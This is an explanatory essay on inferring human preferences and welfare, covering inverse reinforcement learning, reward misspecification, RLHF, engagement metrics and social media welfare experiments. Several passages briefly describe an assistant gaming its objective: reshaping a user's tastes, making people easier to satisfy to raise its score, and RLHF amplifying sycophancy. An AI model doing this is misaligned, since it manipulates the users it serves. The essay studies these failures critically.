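In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a number for each situation or action, and the algorithm looks for behaviour that maximises the total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward from observed behaviour. Its probabilistic form has three steps.

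1. List candidate rewards and give each a starting probability.
2. Choose a model of how people choose, which gives the probability of each action under each candidate.
3. Watch what the person does. Multiply each candidate's probability by the probability it gave to the observed action, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The usual model in the second step is the logistic choice rule, under which people choose the better option more often the larger its advantage. For two options A and B,

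P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to e^(β × U). The number β measures the person's consistency. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the best option.

Suppose the household assistant plays music on ten evenings, and Ben leaves the room on nine of them. The assistant considers three candidate values for how much better leaving is for Ben than staying. It starts by giving each value equal probability and assumes a consistency of 1.

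| Advantage of leaving | Chance that Ben leaves | Probability after one departure | Probability after nine departures in ten evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.975 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.025 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.0000001 |

One departure is weak evidence, since Ben might have left anyway. After ten evenings, the assistant can be nearly certain that the first candidate is the right one among these three.

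Economists and machine learning researchers justify the rule differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but an observer can't see everything that affects them, such as a headache. If these hidden influences have a certain probability distribution, the choices look random to the observer and follow the logistic rule exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rule as a form of noisy optimality, suited to people who make mistakes and have limited information. On the economists' account, Ben stayed that evening because the music suited him, whereas on the second account he made a mistake, and an assistant acting in his interest might have suggested that he leave.

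### Why Ben's 2.2 and Ana's 2.2 are not comparable

Rearranging the logistic rule gives the quantity that Ben's behaviour reveals:

β × (U(leave) − U(stay)) = ln(P(leave) / P(stay)) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

This is the product of Ben's consistency and his utility difference, and the assistant couldn't separate the two factors however many more music evenings it observed. His behaviour fits a consistency of 1 and a difference of 2.2. It also fits a consistency of 11 and a difference of 0.2, which would describe a man who mildly dislikes the music and reliably acts on it, or a consistency of 0.22 and a difference of 10, which would describe someone who can hardly bear the music but is sometimes too distracted to get up. The utility difference given for Ben in the table above therefore depends on the assistant's assumption that his consistency is 1.

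Ten evenings is also a small sample. Someone who leaves on 60% of evenings in the long run has about a one in twenty chance of leaving on at least nine evenings out of ten, and for that person the product is only 0.4.

Ana stays on nine of the ten evenings, so the same calculation gives her 2.2 in favour of staying. The two products are equal in size, which shows only that Ana and Ben are equally predictable. Her pleasure may be much stronger than his annoyance, or much weaker, so an assistant that added the two results and got zero would have no grounds to conclude that the music made no difference to the household. Other clues, such as how quickly Ben gets up, might help, but interpreting them also requires assumptions.

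Comparisons within one person are safer. If Ben leaves on seven film evenings out of ten, the product for films is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If he is equally consistent on film and music evenings, the advantage of leaving is about 2.6 times as large on music evenings. So the rule can produce an interval scale for Ben without gambles. Assuming the wrong consistency only multiplies all his inferred rewards by the same factor, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for a standard model of this kind. This doesn't matter when the assistant chooses for Ben alone, but it can determine what the assistant chooses when it weighs Ben's rewards against Ana's.

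### Choices made with the future in view

Ben may leave the room because he dislikes the music, or because he has to be up at six. When actions have later consequences, the logistic rule applies to an action's total value, which is the immediate reward plus the value of what the person expects to follow. Choices reveal differences in total value, but many different sets of rewards can produce the same totals.

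Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward for each action is defined as the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly, whatever the person's real aims, but it may wrongly predict what they would do if circumstances changed. Economists often rule out such solutions by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every situation. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong. It is better to observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. This can determine the reward up to a constant if the choice model is correct.

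The ambiguity matters less when a system learns and uses the reward in the same setting. Google Maps inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and its routes scored 16 to 24% higher on its measure of quality. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of the method. It shows that the method can work at scale for recommending routes, where the trade-offs between traffic, distance and scenery change little from day to day.

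A system that uses the inferred reward to find new ways of helping someone must also distinguish what they enjoy from what they choose for its later effects. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. It should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health. A common learning algorithm assumes that people judge a sequence of events only by the rewards within it, but people also consider where the sequence leaves them. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the data compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states, the immediate reward that the algorithm infers for each state is actually the state's long-run value.

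They also show how bad the result can be in a world with three states. The person waits in one state for a long time with a reward of 0, passes through an unpleasant preparatory state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward before going back to waiting. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full cycle takes 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or just under 1 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives the preparatory state 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying in that state forever scores 5 per step and completing the cycle scores about 1, so a system that maximises the learned reward stays. The person then gets −1 per step, which is the worst possible average. The example is artificial, but in it an error of 6 points on a scale that runs to 100 makes the system choose the worst policy instead of the best.

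One remedy is to include the future a person expects in the choice model as a separate unknown. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) finds that an algorithm can then recover the right reward even when people have false beliefs about the world. In one simulation, a person believes that a robot can pass through a wall and come out on the far side of the map. Learning is faster when both sequences in a comparison end in the same state, because the person then expects the same future after both, and it cancels out.

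### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

So far the researcher has supplied the choice model. If an algorithm could learn both the choice model and the reward from behaviour, no one would need to decide in advance which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of behaviour alone can provide both. They call the choice model a planner, meaning a procedure that turns any reward into behaviour, biases included.

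1. A person's behaviour is the result of applying their planner to their reward.
2. Suppose an observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching them for longer would then add nothing.
3. Any reward at all fits this behaviour if one pairs it with a suitable planner. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces this behaviour will do.
4. Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Let the complexity of a pair be the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour.
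5. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as this limit allows. One combines a reward of zero for everything with the planner that ignores rewards. Another describes a perfectly rational person whose only aim is to do exactly what they do.
6. Every sensible pair has a reversed twin, in which the person wants the opposite and always acts against what they want. The twin is only slightly longer to describe, because it takes two minus signs.
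7. A sensible pair contains information that the behaviour does not. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how much of each price was bias. People from different cultures judge such matters differently, and so does the same person on different occasions.

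A preference for simplicity therefore favours absurd pairs over sensible ones, and it can hardly distinguish a sensible pair from the same pair with both signs reversed. In Ben's case, a consistency of 1 and a difference of 2.2 give the same product as a consistency of −1 and a difference of −2.2. The second pair describes a music lover who reliably does what is worse for him, and an assistant that accepted it would try to keep him in the room.

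The last premise is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, and support it with psychological evidence and the fact that people have long tried and failed to find a simple theory of human rationality. The premise about reversed twins does not depend on it and is enough to create a serious problem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the sensible pair could be the shortest in a specially designed language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but in any ordinary language a minus sign adds little length.

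Examining a person's brain might help show what they want when their behaviour doesn't. In one poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, someone who knew what the variables stood for could find out by reading the code, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. An observer could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that behaviour would again require an assumption about how she chooses.

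### Adding assumptions about mistakes

People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as acting reasonably. Their result is an argument for stating such assumptions openly. For example, assuming that consistency is positive rules out Ben's reversed twin. That seems safe for someone walking out of a room, but less safe for someone with an addiction.

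Many researchers assume that people make a specific kind of mistake, such as giving too much weight to the near future or being unusually sensitive to risk. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a person who is still finding out what they like. The person follows the logistic rule, but uses their current estimate of each option's reward in place of the true one. The model assumes that the total error in these estimates grows more slowly than time does, so the average error shrinks towards zero. If Ana has only just discovered jazz, an assistant using this model would not treat her early choices as a fair record of her tastes.

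*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers rewards from the behaviour of several imperfect people without modelling their mistakes in detail. It assumes a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour, then looks for the set of rewards consistent with those limits. When the evidence is thin, a set reflects the uncertainty better than a single reward does. But someone has to specify the limits, and behaviour can't show whether they are right.

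Researchers can also train a system to recognise mistakes. Rohin Shah and others tried this in 2019 by learning the choice model and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team ran into significant practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer reward directly from behaviour, and allows the behaviour to be suboptimal in any way. This requires training examples in which the reward is already known. If the reward is a person's welfare, somebody must first have judged what was good for the people in those examples, so the training data contain the normative assumptions.

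### What a wrong choice model does to the inferred reward

No model of human choice will be exactly right. Whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward depends on the kind of error.

Random errors in people's choices have little effect on the inference. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, the logistic rule eventually leads to optimal behaviour as long as people take the best action more often than any other. It fails when they usually take a worse action, as they do under a strong bias. If Ben stays up for one more film on most nights and regrets it every morning, the rule will imply that he prefers late films.

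Errors about how people value the future can be much more harmful. Standard models multiply rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference between the discount factor the algorithm assumes and the person's own, however small, can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

Some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. Suppose we give a person a bonus of 1,000 points for entering a room and take 1,000 away when they leave, shrinking the bonus slightly to allow for the delay. With the right discount factor, the two amounts cancel and the person behaves as before. But if we calculate the bonus for a discount factor of 0.99 and the true one is 0.98, then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points are left over for every step in the room. A bonus of any size would fit the person's behaviour, so the leftover can be any size too. The same problem arises if the algorithm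 is slightly wrong about what people's actions lead to.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and restrictions on the reward can help. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a system that learns from people's comparisons between sequences of events, which it scores using features computed from an imperfect model of its surroundings. In this setting, the error in the learned reward comes partly from limited data and partly from the flawed model, and the paper gives a limit for the part due to the model. More comparisons reduce the error from limited data but can't correct the model. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which better models of human bias reduced large errors in the inferred reward. Improving the model of how people choose is therefore worthwhile, even though a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to be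 good enough in general.

Preferences that form a cycle cause another kind of error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four possible replies from a language model, *a* to *d*. People prefer *b* to *d* 98% of the time, *d* to *c* 94% of the time and *c* to *b* 64% of the time. The logistic rule gives each reply a single score, so it cannot reproduce this cycle. The average log-odds of people's preferences favour *a* and *b* as a group over *c* and *d*, but the best-fitting scores give *a* and *b* the lower average. A system can therefore reverse the direction of people's average preference even with unlimited data and the best possible fit.

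### What the state of a room shows

A household assistant can learn from choices it did not see. A worn pack of cards on the table and a shelf of films still in their wrapping suggest that Ana and Ben would rather spend their evenings playing cards than watching films. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. For each candidate reward, the algorithm considers how a person pursuing that reward could have acted in the past, and calculates how probable those actions make the present state of the room. It then chooses the reward that makes that state most probable.

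In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase breaks easily and can't be mended. If Alice hadn't cared about it, it would probably be broken already, so the robot infers that she wants it intact. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the same kind of inference about people who could have reached their goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet shows no sign of use, they must have avoided it on purpose.

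Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with two simpler rules, one telling a robot to leave things as they are and the other telling it to avoid changes it can't undo. In a room with a toy train, the first rule made the robot break the train at once, because a broken train stays in one place. The new algorithm let the train run. It also inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and from a missing battery that she wanted the train powered. Using up a battery counted as damage under the simpler rules. But the algorithm failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. The vase would have been intact there whether or not she cared about it, so the robot had no evidence that she did and smashed it on its way to the door.

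The algorithm must be given a model of how the world works and told which features matter. If the model doesn't include dust settling by itself, a robot might infer that Alice wants dusty vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxes these requirements by learning the features, along with a model that simulates human actions backwards in time. With this method, a simulated robot reproduced a skill from a single snapshot of it.

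Estimating welfare is also harder in a shared home, because the state of a room depends on what all its occupants did. The worn cards may mean that Ana and Ben both love the game, or that Ana loves it and Ben goes along with her. Even with a good reconstruction of the past, we would still have to work out who wanted what.

### What effort shows

The effort a person will make for an outcome is some evidence of how much it is worth to them. If Ben will walk ten minutes to a card game but not thirty, the game is worth more to him than avoiding the shorter walk but less than avoiding the longer one. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues argue that people routinely reason this way. In their account, which they call the naïve utility calculus, an observer assumes that others weigh an action's rewards against its drawbacks, and infers those rewards and drawbacks from what they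 do.

Even infants seem to make such inferences. Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed babies an animated character that reached each of two targets equally often but made a greater effort for one of them. When the character could later choose freely between the two, the babies looked longer if it chose the one it had made less effort to reach, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. The result held for higher barriers, wider gaps and steeper slopes, so the babies were probably responding to something more general than height or distance. The study is evidence about how people judge value, but it doesn't show that their judgements are correct.

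To infer how much someone values an outcome from the effort they make, an observer has to know how unpleasant that effort is for them. If Ben has a bad knee, a ten-minute walk to a game shows a stronger wish to play than the same walk would for Ana. If he stays at home, he may not care about the game, or his knee may hurt too much. Effort measures the game's value in units of Ben's discomfort, and someone would still have to compare his discomfort with Ana's. Willingness to pay has the same problem, with money in place of effort.

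### From observed values to unobserved ones

Most of the outcomes people care about never come up in their choices. De Font-Reaulx has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody has seen him run away from one. Anyone can still tell that he would rather not have one there, because a scorpion threatens things that people are known to value, such as their health. He proposes that machines reason the same way, using a theory of mind, which is a model of what a person believes and wants.

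In his formula, the value of an outcome *o* is what it is worth in itself, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes *x* that the person cares about. In slightly rearranged form:

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*) − V(not *x*)] × [P(*x* given *o*) − P(*x* given not *o*)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam thinks that a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 20% to 5%, and that having flu is 10 units worse than not having it. The vaccination then has an impact of −10 × (0.05 − 0.20) = 1.5 units. If she values it only as protection against flu, that is its whole value to her. We can also infer how bad she thinks flu is from her choice. If she gets vaccinated knowing it will give her a sore arm, which she considers 1 unit worse than not having one, she must think flu is at least 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, units worse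 than no flu.

This separates means from ends, as the vegetables example requires. A system that watched Miriam and assigned a reward to vaccination itself might offer her more vaccinations, whereas a system that used the formula would look for other ways to keep her from catching flu. But if V(flu) already includes the work she would miss because of flu, listing missed work as a separate outcome in the sum counts it twice. Using the formula also requires a lot of information about Miriam's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they do so only because they think it is harmless, but he leaves the question open. His paper presents an argument and a formula but reports no experiment.

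In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of named values instead of a web of beliefs. Their method learns how well each action serves each value, and then how much weight each agent gives to each value. An agent's overall reward is the weighted sum of those scores. They tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

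Named values make the result easier to inspect than a single unexplained reward, because a user could look at the weights and object to them. But it can be hard to tell which value is behind a choice. If the fastest roads in a city were also the most comfortable, a driver who cared only about speed would take the same routes as one who cared only about comfort. The weights also measure only how an agent trades one value against another, so Ana and Ben could have identical weights even if everything on the list mattered far more to one of them.

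## When people choose what does not make them better off

A driver who takes the slow coastal road every morning shows how much time they will give up for the view. That trade-off is evidence about the driver's welfare only if people tend to choose what is better for them, which they often do. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes, so researchers also look at what people believed when they chose and how they felt afterwards.

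### Where choice and welfare separate

Some bad choices come from false beliefs. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021) describes a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who takes a worse snack in a cafeteria because she doesn't know that mince pies are sweet and contain no meat. Such errors are fairly easy to correct for once we know what the person believed.

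People can also choose badly when they know all the facts. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which children pointed at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and received the tray they had not pointed at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats even though they understood the rule. If their pointing were treated as their preference, it would mean that they wanted fewer treats. Sotala also cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on separate processes in the brain, so a person can crave something without enjoying it.

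People who care about others may choose what is worse for themselves without making any mistake. Suppose Ana is tired and wants to go to bed, but drives a neighbour to hospital instead. If the thought of the neighbour waiting alone would have spoiled her evening, she acts from what the economist Amartya Sen calls sympathy, and the drive may leave her better off. If she goes only because she thinks she should, she acts from what Sen calls commitment, and may knowingly choose what is worse for her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social considerations. An assistant that confuses the two when adding up people's welfare may count the same benefit twice. If Ana asks for a film because Ben likes films,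 the assistant counts Ben's enjoyment once through his choices and again through hers.

Hardship can lower what people ask for. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that preferences adapt to what is available. A tenant who has spent ten years in an unheated flat might turn down heating that would add a little to the rent. He may no longer mind the cold, or he may suffer from it as much as ever but have stopped imagining anything better. His refusal fits both explanations, but if he still suffers, an assistant that relied on his choices would underestimate how much heating would help him.

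A system that learns someone's preferences can also change them. Suppose the household assistant plays Ben short comedy clips every evening for a month, and he then finds whole films slow and asks for clips. The assistant is serving his present taste well, but it has spoiled something he enjoyed when judged by his taste a month ago. A later preference sometimes deserves more weight because the person has learned something. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences that have merely drifted, or adapted to an addictive environment, are no better informed than the ones they replaced. A system that scores itself by how well it satisfies preferences could also raise its score by making people easier to satisfy.

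### A user with an impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform whose users have weak self-control and whose owners want to make them happy but observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

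In the model, a user watches videos one after another. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each video while it is still interested, and after each one it stays interested with probability *q*. Every video also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, worth W. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability *p*, a video appeals to it and the user goes straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

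session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − W)/(1 − *q*) − *p*W/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the videos the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra ones, which add no value but still subtract W each. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table uses *v* = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos per session | Net benefit |
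|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to leave | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Hardest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers who see sessions grow from 10 videos to 14 can't tell from session length whether the user's benefit has risen to 7 or fallen to 1. If they keep making the feed harder to leave, sessions lengthen until the user abruptly stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the longest sessions bring the user no net benefit, because sessions lengthen as *p* rises, up to the point where visiting is no better for the user than staying away.

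Most real changes to a feed affect several of these quantities at once. Suppose that as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, the value of each video also rises, from 1.5 towards 2.5. Under the formulas, the user then benefits most from sessions of about 12 videos, and the longest sessions, of about 24 videos, again bring no benefit. So more engagement indicates more benefit only up to a point, and session length doesn't show where that point is.

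The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. This assumption about welfare is plausible for someone who deletes an app and reinstalls it a week later, but the behaviour doesn't establish it. Information about what users want can also get lost inside a company. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender system, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market.

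### Leaving social media alone and leaving it together

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised experiment that paid people to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The people paid to stay off spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, knew less about the news, and held less polarised political views. Their reported wellbeing rose, though how far to trust that result depends on the survey scales.

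Afterwards, they used Facebook much less and put a lower price on it. If they learned from the month off what life without Facebook was like, their earlier valuations partly reflected a mistake, and Allcott and colleagues say that standard measures may overstate what the platform is worth to its users. A list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would weigh the loss of news knowledge against the gain in reported wellbeing.

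Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a gap that doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. They asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, using a payment method designed to make honest answers the best strategy. Each student priced three situations. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. These are the average answers of active users:

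| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves when the other participants have also agreed to leave for pay | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave together, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Of the TikTok users, 92% wanted money to quit if others stayed, yet 60% would have paid for everyone to quit. For Instagram, the shares were 86% and 46%. Among users who would prefer a world without the platform, the most common reason they gave for still using it was fear of missing out.

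The first row compares using TikTok with being off it while friends stay on, and the last compares using it with a campus where hardly anyone does. Adding the two TikTok figures suggests that being left out costs a user about $79 compared with a campus without TikTok. Choosing to stay on the platform shows only that staying is better than being left out. An assistant that noticed Ben's regrets and persuaded him to quit alone could therefore make him worse off.

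The result might instead reflect students' dislike of technology companies, or of seeing other people on their phones. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, where being the only person without one should matter less. The value of those apps also fell when everyone gave them up together, but it stayed well above zero. A bigger worry is that the participants may differ from other users, since only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants in the Instagram study also put the chance of a mass deactivation at only about 45%, although those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

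Estimates that leave out non-users may understate the harm a product does. According to The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, students who use TikTok would pay an average of $24 to remove it from campus, and the average rises to $43 when students who don't use it are included. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Non-User Externalities*, surveyed people about 25 product markets and found that products often make life worse for people who don't have them, which pressures those people to adopt them.

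### Predicted happiness and the better-paid job

People also choose against their own happiness when nobody is pressuring them and no app is involved. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical decisions, such as whether to take a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night or one paying $140,000 that allowed 6. They asked which option people would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Most people answered both questions, and the others answered only one.

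People's choices matched their predictions of happiness 83% of the time, and most of the mismatches went in the same direction. Of patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose more money, and only 1% did the reverse. The figures were 7% and 1% in a national telephone sample, and 23% and 1% among Cornell students who expected one job to make them happier than the other. In all seven scenarios that offered money, people favoured it more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. The gap was widest when students chose between following their interests and a more practical career. Of those who expected a difference in happiness, 35% would take the practical career even though they thought they would be happier following their interests.

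A choice between an apple and an orange tested the method, because little except enjoyment should matter in that choice. People's choices conflicted with their predicted happiness in only 5% of answers, and in no consistent direction. In other scenarios, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain choices that predicted happiness did not, but predicted happiness was still the best single predictor.

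Forecasting errors can't explain these conflicts, because Benjamin and colleagues compared choices with people's own forecasts. A hedonist can say that the students were about to make themselves worse off. A desire theorist can reply that they wanted a purposeful career more than a happy one and would get what they wanted. The data fit both views, but they count against treating choices and happiness surveys as interchangeable measures, especially when money is at stake. The choices were hypothetical, and with real salaries people might choose the money more often or think harder about sleep.

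### What users ask of AI assistants

Developers usually train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce replies that score well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people making these comparisons mostly judge qualities of the reply itself, such as how well it follows the instructions. They can do this well without considering whether the reply is good for the person who asked. For example, a well-argued essay would score highly even if the student who asked for it needed to practise writing one.

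Open-ended answers reveal wishes that paired comparisons miss. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written by people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. People meant different things by "truthfulness". Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about how human an assistant should seem, and many distinguished what it should do by default from what it should do on request.

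Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, with agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More importantly for welfare, the answers record what people say they want from an assistant, and the study did not follow anyone to see whether getting it made them better off.

Edelman and colleagues object to using preferences as a target because preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. The choice to put career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which would represent why a person cares about something and how that concern relates to their other concerns. This approach addresses a real weakness, but they say it is still mostly theoretical.

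### Bernheim and Rangel's remedy

Economists have tried to keep choice as the guide to welfare while allowing for its inconsistencies. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) separate the options a person chooses between from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as its timing or which option is the default. One can tell the two apart by asking what changes when somebody else decides on the person's behalf. A car's colour is part of the option because it stays the same whoever picks the car, while the moment at which the person chooses is an ancillary condition.

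In the method Thoma describes, the analyst first discards choices that are clearly mistakes, such as the vegetarian's. One option then counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Ben picks cards over a film when the assistant asks at noon, picks the film over cards when it asks at nine in the evening, and never picks silence when either is on offer. Cards and the film both count as better for him than silence, but the method leaves open which of the two is better.

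This ranking can't go round in a circle, unlike the comparisons of tuberculosis treatments, because Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something from every finite set of options. If *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *c* beat *a*, a person offered all three couldn't choose any of them, since they never choose an option when one that beats it is available.

It is hard to decide which choices to discard. Edelman and colleagues object that an analyst can't tell from a record of preferences which conditions are ancillary or how much information is enough, and so has to bring in outside judgements about what is good for people. Bernheim and Rangel partly concede this. When someone chooses differently in advance and in the moment, they say, one analyst may trust the calmer advance choice, while another may think that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. They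 add that the analysts can't settle the dispute by looking at the pattern of choices. In Ben's case, the assistant will favour cards if it discards his evening choices and films if it discards his noon choices.

The objection is weaker for factual errors. To discard the vegetarian's choice, we need to know what she believed and that she likes sweet things, but we don't need to decide whether welfare is pleasure or desire satisfaction. Failures of self-control are harder, because someone has to decide which of a person's conflicting choices to count. When a person chooses consistently, the method has nothing to correct. The tenant who always refuses heating unambiguously chooses the cold flat, and an addict who takes the drug at every opportunity unambiguously chooses the drug. Calling either choice a mistake requires a view about what is good for them.

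### The case for deferring to people's choices

Thoma defends deferring to people's own judgements, and uses "welfare" broadly to mean whatever measure of effects on individuals goes into evaluating a policy. One defence is that people's attitudes determine what is good for them, or are the best available evidence of it. Two others are respect for autonomy and the idea that a government should stay neutral between conceptions of the good life, and these apply even when a person is wrong about their own good.

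The economist Robert Sugden, whose work Thoma discusses, warns against correcting people in the name of their "latent" preferences, the consistent preferences they would supposedly have without their biases. He thinks this wrongly assumes an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell. Thoma presents the problem as a dilemma. If latent preferences already exist in people's heads, every inconsistency would have to involve acting against their better judgement, which is implausible. If they are what people would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what those people care about now. For example, someone who already knew everything in the library might not want to read, but that is no reason to cancel the library card of someone who doesn't have that knowledge.

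Sugden proposes instead that people are better off whenever their set of options expands. This avoids second-guessing anyone, but it can't rank two sets when each contains something the other lacks. The TikTok results raise another problem, because a new platform adds the option of using it but makes staying off worse, so it doesn't simply expand anyone's options. Thoma prefers Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which can compare the options themselves and doesn't require a consistent inner self.

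The autonomy argument is a good reason not to hide the films from Ben, but it isn't evidence that late films are good for him. Even an assistant that defers to Ben can't avoid influencing him, because the order in which it lists the evening's options may affect what he picks, just as the placement of food in a cafeteria affects what people eat. If it has spent a month making him fond of comedy clips, it has partly caused his request for another one.

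When a choice has no clear best option, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to help the person make an informed decision without claiming to know the answer. With Ben, it could point out at noon that he has been picking films in the evening and cards at lunchtime, and ask which habit he wants it to support. But his answer would be another choice made at noon, and it wouldn't establish how the evenings feel to him.

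## Predicting how events feel from video, text and facial reactions

To find out how the evenings feel to Ben, the assistant could watch his face, or it could predict his feelings from the film and from how other people react to similar films. Researchers have built both kinds of system. Neither uses choices as evidence, so a craving or a misread label doesn't cause the errors it causes in inverse reinforcement learning. But researchers can easily build a system that predicts the wrong person's feelings.

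### Viewers, people on screen and lasting effects

Suppose Ana and Ben watch a clip of a skateboarder falling off a handrail. Ana laughs, Ben winces, and the skateboarder is in pain from a broken wrist. The clip would be labelled amusing based on viewers' reports, but painful based on judgements about how the skateboarder feels. A system that recommends videos needs to predict how viewers feel, whereas a household robot that sees someone fall needs to predict how that person feels. A robot trained only on viewers' reports might classify an injury that looks funny as a pleasant event.

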